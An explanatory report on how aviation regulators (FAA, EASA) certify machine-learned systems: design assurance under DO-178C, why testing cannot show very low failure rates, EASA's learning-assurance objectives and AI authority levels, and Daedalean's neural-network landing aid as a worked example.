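# Certification of learned systems and human authority over AI design

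## What certification asks of a design, and why learned systems strain it

Certification is a regulator's formal approval of a product's design, based on evidence that the design meets legal safety rules. Aircraft need it before they carry passengers, as do many medical devices before doctors use them and, in much of the world, cars before dealers sell them. Its methods were developed for machines and programs that engineers specify in detail and then build to the specification. Learned systems depart from that pattern because at least one of their functions is determined by training on data instead of by written rules. For example, a camera system can pick out a runway because its makers trained it on thousands of pictures of runways. Regulators in aviation, medicine and road transport are now writing rules for approving such systems.

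Those rules also bear on who designs a system. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Human design authority means that people decide how to build a system, can explain why they built it that way, and answer for the result. Methods that use more computation and less human design have often overtaken hand-built ones, a pattern that AI researchers call the bitter lesson. If such methods also prove better for designing agents, companies gain by removing people from the design work. Can a legal certification requirement keep people designing agents?

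### What a certificate covers, and who answers for it

An aircraft type certificate records a regulator's finding that a design meets the airworthiness regulations. Software does not get its own certificate. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers because the hazards lie in a program's surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety apart from the function it performs in a particular aircraft. For example, an error in an altitude calculation is harmless on a passenger's seat-back map but can be dangerous in an autopilot.

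The company that applies for the certificate is responsible for the design. The FAA's guidance on software approval, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), requires the applicant to do the planned work, produce the evidence and hand over any of it on request. FAA staff need not read all of it, and the agency may choose to stay out of the liaison process on some projects. The process therefore relies mostly on the company's own engineers. When the company later modifies approved software, it must analyse what the change affects and do any verification the analysis shows is needed.

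The FAA intends to keep this arrangement for AI. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarises the agency's 2024 roadmap, in which the FAA cautions against treating AI as a person and leaves accountability with the designers and developers.

### How engineers assure a conventional flight program

Developers usually get airborne software approved by following DO-178C, a guidance document that the US aviation standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European equivalent, ED-12C, has the same content. The FAA also accepts other means of compliance. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the corresponding guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows any alternative that ensures an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approves.

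Certification starts with how severe a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) distinguishes five classes of failure condition, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The worst failure a program could contribute to sets its assurance level, which determines how much evidence the applicant must produce.

| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
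|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition inside every decision, with proof that each can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, in each direction |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No measure required |
| E | No safety effect | DO-178C sets no objectives |

For an autopilot that holds altitude, systems engineers write a requirement that the aircraft stay within a stated distance of the selected altitude while in altitude-hold mode. Software engineers refine this into high-level requirements for the program, such as how often it compares measured with selected altitude and how sharply it may pitch the nose. They refine those into low-level requirements, which specify details such as the formula, the limits and the response to a sensor that stops sending data, so that a programmer can write the code without making further design decisions. Engineers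 trace each piece of code up to a low-level requirement and each requirement down to code. Testers write their tests from the requirements and trace each test to the requirement it checks.

This two-way traceability reveals requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for, which may run unexpectedly in flight. The coverage measures in the table help find the same errors. Because the tests come from the requirements, if they never exercise some of the code, then a test or requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

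Engineers call all of this design assurance, or development assurance. It is planned, documented work during development that gives confidence that the team has found and corrected its design errors. The level determines how closely this work examines the program itself. At Level D, the FAA's guidance leaves the source code and the design description out of the data that define the approved design. So even for ordinary software, regulators look more closely at the inside of a program when the program could do more harm.

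DO-178C is mostly a set of objectives, and it leaves unstated much of the reasoning that connects them to safety. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out that reasoning as an assurance case. A safety case is one kind of assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A common definition adds that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Holloway and Graydon drop those adjectives because a document may be presented as a good safety case and turn out, on evaluation, to be none of these things. They also observe that DO-178C depends on a separate safety process and on system requirements that come from outside the software team. If either is wrong, the code can trace perfectly to its requirements and still perform the wrong function.

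### Why testing alone cannot do the job

An outsider might ask why anyone bothers with all this paperwork when the finished program could simply run until its reliability is plain. The obstacle is arithmetic. For functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, engineers usually aim at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, one failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then about e^(−*pT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

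e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *pT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*p*.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would still need 340 years, and any change to the program would mean restarting the test.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. At that rate, the expected time to a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours of testing, which would take 1.14 million years with one unit or 114 years with ten thousand.

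Butler and Finelli also ruled out two ways around the problem. The first was to track how a program's reliability improves as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. They fitted such trends to six experimental programs and found that the last bug engineers would have to remove to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. The second was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, the combined system looks extremely reliable. But nobody can show that failures are independent at such low rates, and where experimenters could check, they were not. In the best-known trial, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

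Butler and Finelli themselves note that the argument applies only to systems that take in many inputs every second. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target. Less demanding targets also take less testing. By the 3/*p* rule, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which is about four months for a hundred units running day and night.

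At the top levels, measurement cannot provide the necessary confidence, so aviation relies on design assurance. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its specification, even though the methods are mostly code review, analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to faulty requirements instead. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers of an automatic nose-down function had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

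A good safety record does not prove that the standard produced it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway grant that aviation software has been safe, but add that little is known about whether such standards "work", or even what working would mean. Skilled engineers, cautious companies and slow change may partly explain the record. This uncertainty matters for learned systems because nobody can say with confidence which parts of the old practice a new one can safely drop.

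### What goes missing when a system learns

For the camera that finds a runway, no team can write low-level requirements covering everything a runway may look like in rain, glare and snow. Engineers instead collect images, mark the runway in each, choose the structure of a neural network and run a training program. The program adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the network's errors on these images become small. In the finished product, the weights determine the network's output, as hand-written code determines the autopilot's.

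In a learned system, an engineer can trace a requirement to a dataset and a training run, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, people cannot read meaning off the weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what aviation certification implies for AI governance, states in DO-178C's terms that there is no low-level design to trace, because the training process and the weights have replaced source code.

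The same paper treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic by design, which overstates the problem. A network whose weights are fixed will usually give the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is that nobody wrote the rule the network follows, so no reviewer can compare it with the requirement.

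Test coverage also fails for neural networks. In ordinary code, a test takes one path and leaves others untouched, and the untouched code can point to functions nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, and the score is almost no help in finding unrequested functions.

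The behaviour now depends on data. The same training program yields a different function when given different images, and a gap in the images becomes a gap in the function that no code review will find. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe a shift in authorship, in which machine learning objectives are not directly defined and decisions about detail pass from people to the machine as systems become autonomous. The makers need to know how well the model generalises, meaning how well it performs on data it was not trained on. Any answer holds only for conditions like those in the test data, which is why the operational design domain (ODD) matters. The ODD is the stated range of conditions in which the makers intend a system or model to work. For the runway camera, it might cover daylight, certain kinds of runway and a minimum visibility.

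These losses matter most at the levels where testing is weakest. Testing can measure a modest failure rate if the tests resemble real use. Assurance against catastrophic failure has to rest on knowledge of the design, and a trained system has much less design for engineers to inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, judge the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning. In the companion paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, they suggest putting a "guard" around a component that nobody can assure strongly. The guard is a simpler, well-assured part that checks the component's behaviour as it runs. Engineers can understand the guard's design, but they still lack that understanding of the learned component.

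### Three meanings of "human-understood"

Saying that people must understand a system before a regulator approves it can mean at least three things. They may need to understand what the system is for, in which conditions it should work, and which of its failures are dangerous. They may need to know where the data came from, why the team made its development choices, and how it trained and tested the version on sale. Or they may need to understand the internal mechanism that produces the outputs well enough to explain a particular result and predict what a change would do.

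For a conventional program at the higher assurance levels, engineers learn what the program is for, how it was built and how it works by refining its requirements down to code. With a trained network, they can know the first two without knowing the third. A team may know exactly what its runway camera is for and be able to account for every image in the dataset, yet have no idea why the network classified a wet taxiway as a runway.

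Engineers can understand a mechanism without knowing every part of it. Nobody remembers every detail of a large conventional program either. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that understanding something means being able to use an account of it to reason, explain and act, and that a simplified account may serve better than a complete one. A rough but reliable model of how a network reaches its outputs could therefore count as understanding, if engineers had one.

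Bloomfield is more worried about a different shortfall, where all the documents are present but the people relying on them lack understanding. The paper generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation, that the people who decide must understand the relevant risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them. Automated tools can now produce fluent safety arguments that no one has thought through, and reviewers tend to mistake that fluency for their own comprehension until someone asks them to explain the argument step by step. Bloomfield proposes that each participant set out what they understand in a personal statement that others can challenge. The proposal has yet to be evaluated, but the worry applies to any regime that treats paperwork as evidence of understanding.

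If a regulator requires people to understand only a system's purpose and limits, a company could write down the goal and the operating conditions, leave the rest of the design to AI, and still pass. Requiring people to understand the data and process would keep them closer to the work, though perhaps as reviewers of choices that an AI system had made. Only a requirement to understand the mechanism would rule out designs that no person can explain, and it might also rule out most neural networks. The question for each regime, beginning with EASA's learning assurance for aviation, is therefore which of these three kinds of understanding it requires.

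## EASA's learning assurance for aviation

EASA has responded to the loss of a readable low-level design by extending design assurance to data, training and trained models. It calls this learning assurance and describes it in a series of concept papers, which show companies the requirements it expects to include in binding rules. Issue 01 (December 2021) covered learned systems that assist a person, and Issue 02 (March 2024) added systems that work with a person as a team. Issue 03 followed in June 2026, and EASA's consultation page labels it a proposed issue. The papers are not law, but EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying them through special conditions, the extra requirements a regulator writes when a design has a feature that existing rules do not cover.

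In Issue 02, EASA defines learning assurance as the "planned and systematic actions used to substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence," that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. They must have done this well enough for the component to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and provide "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Ordinary design assurance also aims to find and correct errors, but it does not quantify how well a program performs. Regulators accept that disciplined development has made software errors unlikely enough, and they calculate failure probabilities only for hardware. A trained network will get some inputs wrong even if its developers made no mistake. EASA therefore asks for a stated level of performance and evidence that the network will maintain it on new inputs.

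### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side until they reach code, then test back up the right side, from single pieces of code to the whole system. EASA's version is a W, made of two Vs side by side. In the left-hand V, developers specify the component, collect data, train a model and verify it. In the right-hand V, they convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again. The company applying for approval has to show how it met each of EASA's numbered objectives. Those labelled DA cover planning, requirements and architecture, those labelled DM cover data management, and those labelled LM cover learning management.

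Consider a hypothetical ice advisor for a small turboprop airliner. A camera watches the front edge of the wing, and a neural network classifies each picture by whether ice has formed. The crew sees an advisory and decides whether to switch on the de-icing system. Because the aircraft keeps its ordinary ice probe as the main detector, the safety assessment in this example rates the worst effect of a wrong advisory as major, which means Level C.

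Before the W begins, the company identifies who will use the advisor and for which tasks (CO-01 and CO-02). It then writes a concept of operations (CO-04), which includes the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system must work. For this advisor, those are the altitudes, temperatures and weather in which the airliner may fly. EASA also expects the company to involve pilots' representatives from planning through to certification, and to document how it used their input (CO-05).

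The company next plans its learning assurance (DA-01) and writes requirements for the "constituent" (DA-02), EASA's word for the model together with the ordinary software and hardware that prepare its inputs and handle its outputs. For example, the advisor might be required to detect 98% of ice patches thicker than two millimetres. DA-02 also calls for monitoring requirements, so the constituent must detect pictures unlike those it was designed for and record data for later analysis.

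Under DA-03, the company defines the operational design domain (ODD), which restates the operational domain in terms of the conditions that affect the model. The ODD keeps altitude and temperature and adds contrast, blur from vibration and the colour of the wing's paint, because these change the pictures without changing how the aircraft flies. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. If the network performs badly in the dark, the company can restrict its use to daylight and to nights with the wing light on.

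The two domains partly make up for the traceability that learned systems lose. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of Issue 03's opening chapters, EASA now calls them a "proxy" for it. An engineer who cannot show which rule produced an output can still show that the output arose within the declared conditions. This is weaker evidence. If the advisor misses ice on a clear afternoon, an investigator can learn from the ODD that the network should have detected it, but not why it failed to.

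Next, under DA-04, the company defines data quality requirements. For the ice advisor, these might be that every picture has a record of its aircraft, flight and time, that the resolution is high enough to show two millimetres of ice, and that two trained people label each picture separately. The requirements must also cover how the files are protected against corruption, how completely the pictures represent the ODD, and how independent the test pictures are of the rest. Under DA-05, the company specifies how it will prepare the pictures in development and in flight, for instance by cropping them to the edge of the wing. Under DA-06, it describes a preliminary architecture.

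The company then validates all of this (DA-07). EASA expects experts in the system and in the model to review whether the ODD is correct and complete. An icing specialist might notice that the company has forgotten freezing drizzle, which can form ice further back on the wing, outside the camera's view. No statistical test on the collected pictures would reveal that omission, because none of them would show that ice.

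Some requirements emerge only during training. For example, developers might find that sunlight on wet paint causes the network to make errors, and decide to suppress the advisory when glare exceeds a certain limit. Nobody working on the aircraft asked for that limit, but it leaves the crew without an advisory on some sunny days. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the company must report such derived requirements to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, and show that someone has checked their effects.

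#### Data and training

The company collects pictures that fit the ODD (DM-01), labels them (DM-02), and cleans and formats them (DM-03 and DM-04). It may crop or rotate pictures, or generate synthetic ones, to fill gaps. DM-05 covers features that engineers build by hand, such as a speed calculated from positions and times. It rarely applies to image networks, which learn their own features.

DM-06 requires three separate datasets. Developers use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to compare versions during training, and they keep the test set out of training. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. The ice advisor's developers should divide their pictures by flight instead of by frame, since two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

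Under DM-07, the company verifies the data. EASA describes one method for checking completeness, which divides the ODD into cells and counts the data points in each. With six bands of temperature, four of light, five of airspeed and three of cloud, the ice advisor has 360 cells. A collection of 60,000 pictures would average 167 per cell, though some cells might still be empty. Adding two more conditions with five bands each would create 9,000 cells, with an average of fewer than seven pictures per cell. Pictures also vary in ways that no list of conditions captures, and EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background. Drawing on MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, EASA concludes that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

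Before training starts, the company describes the structure of the model (LM-01) and sets requirements for the learning process (LM-02). These cover the learning algorithm, the expected performance on each dataset, and the acceptable limits for stability and robustness. They also cover the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If missing real ice is worse than raising a false alarm, the loss function should penalise missed ice more heavily. Under LM-03, the company must qualify the training software and hardware to the extent that it relies on them. Under LM-04, it should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform in service than in development. EASA concedes that for large networks the theoretical bounds are often too loose to be useful.

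#### Two rounds of verification

After training, the developers run the test pictures through the model and compare the results with the requirements. They also check that a small change in brightness or blur does not change its verdict, and that it works in rare conditions near the edge of the ODD. LM-02 required them to set the limits beforehand, so they cannot choose limits to suit the results.

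Engineers often have to change the model again before installing it on an aircraft, because the onboard computer may have far less memory than the training machines. They might store each weight with fewer digits or remove connections that contribute little. Either change can alter the model's output for some images, so the team repeats the tests on the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model. The team follows ordinary software and hardware assurance for the program around it.

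Finally, people independent of the development work review the data and the learning. They check that the ODD still describes the product and that the datasets met the requirements under DA-04. This review matters because the test results also depend on the data. If the people labelling the pictures mistook frost for bare metal, the network may have learned the same mistake, and its wrong answers will count as correct in the test.

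### How far people must understand the model

By the end of the W-shaped process, the company knows in detail what the ice advisor is for and how its developers made it. EASA expects the company to know less about how the advisor works internally. The agency aims to open the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable", and what is practicable depends partly on who needs the explanation.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI system produces its results, at the right time and in the right detail. Development and post-operational explainability serves engineers, certification staff, maintenance workers and accident investigators. They want to relate inputs to outputs, find where the model stops working and detect bias. Operational explainability serves pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate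 what the system will do and decide whether to trust it during operation.

The ice advisor might show the crew an outline around the suspected patch of ice. An engineer might study heat maps that show, for thousands of pictures, which areas most affected the network's output. If the maps keep highlighting the wing light instead of the wing, the network has probably learned a false clue. Such evidence can expose an error without revealing the full rule the network follows.

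EASA also acknowledges that applicants "may not always be able to open" the black box far enough to meet all the objectives. As a fallback, the applicant must deal with the remaining risk in some other way, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. The ice probe could do this for the advisor by serving as Bloomfield and Rushby's guard. EASA can therefore accept a network whose mechanism no person understands, as long as people understand its surroundings and the consequences of failure are modest.

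The objectives also leave open whether people or software make the design choices. EASA addresses them to "the applicant", which is a company. It allows automated labelling and notes that teams can automate feature selection, though it doubts that they can automate every step. LM-01 requires a description of the model's structure, which a company could supply whether an engineer chose the structure or a search program found it. People are harder to replace in the expert review of the ODD, the judgement that a dataset is complete, and the consultation with pilots. But EASA presents even these mostly as anticipated means of compliance, which are methods it expects to accept, and a company may propose others. Issue 02 thus gives people a much firmer role in specification and review than in designing the model.

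### Limits on criticality and change

EASA does not yet accept this process for the most safety-critical functions. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labeled data such as the ice pictures, only below item development assurance levels (IDAL) A and B. It sets equivalent limits for air traffic equipment. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, only at IDAL D, the lowest level that carries any objectives. EASA cites limited experience in service and the lack of proven methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels. The limits are also consistent with the large amount of testing needed to demonstrate very low failure rates, since learning assurance depends heavily on measured performance.

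Companies cannot avoid the ceiling by adding a backup. In conventional designs, engineers may build two independent channels to a lower assurance level than a single channel would need. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside an AI constituent. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs is one good reason for caution, since two networks trained on similar pictures may well fail on the same ones.

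Issue 02 covers only models that developers freeze before EASA approves them, and the applicant must confirm that the system cannot learn in service. The ice advisor's makers can retrain it in their laboratory on new pictures, but the retrained network counts as a changed design, which they must verify before it flies. Meanwhile, they watch for drift, a gradual mismatch between the training data and the world, which could arise if an airline repaints its wings or switches to a de-icing fluid that leaves a sheen. Freezing the model leaves the decision to change it with the company, since nothing in the aircraft can alter the approved weights.

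### Who holds authority in flight

A separate scale, the AI levels, describes how much authority a system takes from the person using it. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the pilot or controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Full |
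| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The ice advisor is Level 1A if it only reports ice, 1B if it recommends switching on the de-icing system, and 2A if it operates that system itself while the pilot watches and can overrule it. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and divides tasks with them as the flight develops. At 3A, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert. A system's level reflects the most it can do, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

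Much of the current work is at the lower levels of this scale. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a cockpit system shown at an EASA event in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós, promises that the pilot "remains the decision-maker". EASA considers that accountability at Levels 1 and 2 stays as it is today, with the end user answerable for the operation. It says Level 3 will need separate consideration, because it is hard to hold a person accountable in the usual way for decisions that the system had full authority to make.

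The scale measures authority over a system's operation, not over its design. AI tools could design almost all of a Level 1A system that leaves every decision to the pilot, and people could specify every rule in a Level 3B system. A regulator can therefore require a pilot in command without requiring a human designer.

### From concept paper to regulation

EASA took its first step towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025. The notice covers data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and ways of complying with them, and EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and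 ethics among the notice's subjects.

The comment period ran for three months and closed in February 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing among the members of the group that helped write the proposal, so some of the companies that may have to follow the rules helped draft them. EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal in a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

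EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Its terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and ground handling among those EASA intends to amend. In late May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no second AI proposal, and in September Ryan described the agency as still moving towards requirements for each domain.

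#### What Issue 03 would add

While that rulemaking continues, EASA is extending its concept papers to more capable systems. EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 to comment for ten weeks, until 12 August 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stored knowledge. It also covers Level 3, including operations with no human user present. A new Level 0 covers systems that process information in the background, without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

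For Level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. In the delegated form, however, one machine supervises another during the flight, and people exercise control mainly through the supervisor's design. If AI tools also designed the supervisor, little human control would remain beyond the original specification and final approval.

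Issue 03 may also soften the limits on criticality. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports a proposal to lower a system's required assurance level by one grade if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Neither the summary nor EASA's announcement mentions lifting the ban on learned items at IDAL A and B. Even if that ban stays, the reduction could matter a great deal, because a function that now needs Level B might drop to Level C, where EASA accepts supervised learning. There is some logic to the proposal, since conventional safety assessment covers only the harm a failure could do, and refusing a system that would prevent accidents can also lead to deaths. But a company would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system had flown much. The proposal does allow trial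 runs in "shadow operations" to collect evidence.

Neither account of Issue 03 reports that it accepts models that keep learning in service. EASA's conference paper is consistent with the old rule, since it lists model updates among the things that may disturb an AI system and includes configuration control (knowing exactly which version is in use) in AI assurance.

Issue 02 placed large language models within EASA's long-term plans but outside its own technical scope. According to the summary, Issue 03 would admit ready-made models under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. Learning assurance would be much harder to apply to these models. A company that buys one did not choose most of its training data and usually cannot inspect them, so it would struggle to trace the data to their origin as DA-04 calls for. The company could still test the model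 on its intended task, but its evidence would then come mostly from performance, and its staff would understand less about how the model was made than the ice advisor's developers understand about theirs.

### The FAA roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed than EASA's papers. It sets out principles, such as starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards, instead of numbered objectives. It also separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Many technical questions remain open in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

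Both agencies have supported a joint standard that should eventually supply more of the detail. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, set up a shared committee in 2019. The standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, covers aircraft and air traffic equipment. SAE Update (2024), SAE's magazine, reported that members had mapped EASA's objectives to the draft's, so a company that follows the standard should find much of the W familiar.

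In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) contrasts conventional design, "done by humans for humans", with machine learning models whose design is "not directly understandable by humans". The standard allows such models but restricts their use to limit harm. Its first version covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training, and only up to Level C for aircraft. For air traffic equipment, the 2025 draft goes one grade higher than EASA's Issue 02 allows. Within those limits, the slides treat safety as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which leaves little role for explaining how a model works.

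The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By that month, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the new date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page shows a target of June 2027 for a report on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning.

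### Objections from developers

One complaint is that EASA tells developers what to prove but not how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, credits EASA with high-level objectives but finds no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them, and little on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the model. The makers of the ice advisor would meet this problem at DM-07. They would know that their pictures had to represent the ODD, but nobody could tell them how many pictures each of the 360 cells needed.

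EASA largely concedes the point in Issue 02, which warns that current technology may not meet some objectives and leaves gaps in the means of compliance for research and industry standards to fill. MLEAP has since studied methods for measuring generalisation, completeness and robustness. EASA defends setting objectives first on the grounds that companies can see early what it will expect of them, and its ceiling on criticality limits the damage if the methods turn out to be poor.

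Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* also reports concern that compliance will require heavy investment, slow development and make companies less competitive. EASA's general answer is proportionality. In its September 2026 paper, EASA argues that the effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. It applies the same principle to AI tools used inside approved companies, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Proportionality reduces compliance costs for a minor function, but it does little for a company that wants to use machine learning in a higher-risk one. Until the joint standard appears, such a company has to agree many of its methods with EASA project by project, with no assurance that EASA will accept the same evidence for the next project.

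## Two aircraft neural networks examined in detail

Companies trying to meet EASA's objectives have few worked examples to follow. The fullest public one is a landing aid made by Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. EASA and Daedalean studied it in a joint project that ended in March 2020 and produced the W-shaped process. A follow-up, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), examined a network that spots other aircraft and covered steps the first project had left out, such as moving a trained model to flight hardware without losing its performance guarantees. Daedalean then took the landing aid through the W-shaped process with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

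The second example, ACAS Xu, is a set of much smaller networks that advise a drone how to avoid a collision. Researchers have proved mathematical statements about how these networks behave, which nobody has done for the landing aid.

### How the landing aid works

The landing aid gives the pilot of a small aircraft guidance similar to that of a radio landing system at larger airports, but it needs only a forward-facing camera and a database of runways. The camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds the runways in each picture, and the pilot selects a runway. The system cuts out the area around that runway, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network, the runway extractor. The extractor outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides.

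Ordinary code then calculates the aircraft's position from the six numbers and the runway's real width. It needs the width, which it takes from the database, because a wide runway far away looks like a narrow one nearby. The code then uses a filter to smooth the estimates from successive pictures.

This division of labour lets people check the network without understanding it. The display draws the outline over the camera picture. If the lines match the runway and the database is correct, the calculated position will be right. On one test approach, the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and height. Comparing the outlines could not reveal this error.

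The extractor is really four networks with the same structure and about 2.25 million weights each, trained from different random starting points. Each also estimates its own uncertainty, and strong disagreement among the four suggests that a picture is unlike the training data. The loss function discourages both false confidence and excessive caution. For a single output with error *e* and stated standard deviation σ, the loss is, apart from a constant:

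ln σ + *e*²/(2σ²)

If the error is 2 degrees, a predicted uncertainty of 1 degree gives a loss of 2.0, 2 degrees gives 1.2, and 4 degrees gives 1.5. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's predicted uncertainty matches the typical size of its errors. The system can then withhold guidance when the uncertainty is too high.

The operational design domain (ODD) covers approaches between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from a hard-surfaced, clearly marked runway, at an angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees. Visibility must exceed 4 kilometres, and the sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Daedalean also set limits on the pictures, including ranges for brightness, contrast and sharpness. Ordinary software can check these limits in flight.

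### What the data and tests revealed

Daedalean collected pictures at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained annotators marked the runway in more than 200,000 of them, which took over 1,100 hours at about 20 seconds a picture. The team added 30,000 synthetic pictures, then cropped, rotated and recoloured the training pictures to produce about 100 million examples. Its storage system kept each file permanently, with a record of the files it came from, so an engineer could trace a trained model back to particular flights.

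Balduzzi and colleagues describe four attempts to train the first network, which finds runways. The first model fitted its training pictures but did worse and worse on new ones. The second, simpler model learned too little. The third came closer to the target after the engineers varied the size of the training steps, and the fourth reached it with smaller steps and more varied pictures. The engineers had a reason for each change, but they could find out whether it had worked only by measuring the error.

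The team tested how well the runway extractor generalised on several validation sets, some much more like the training data than others. The table shows its errors, measured at one point during training, in the angle between the runway's sides.

| Validation pictures | Median error | Error exceeded by 5% of pictures | Errors within the stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from the training flights | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
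| Withheld approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| Withheld approaches in Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| Withheld approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

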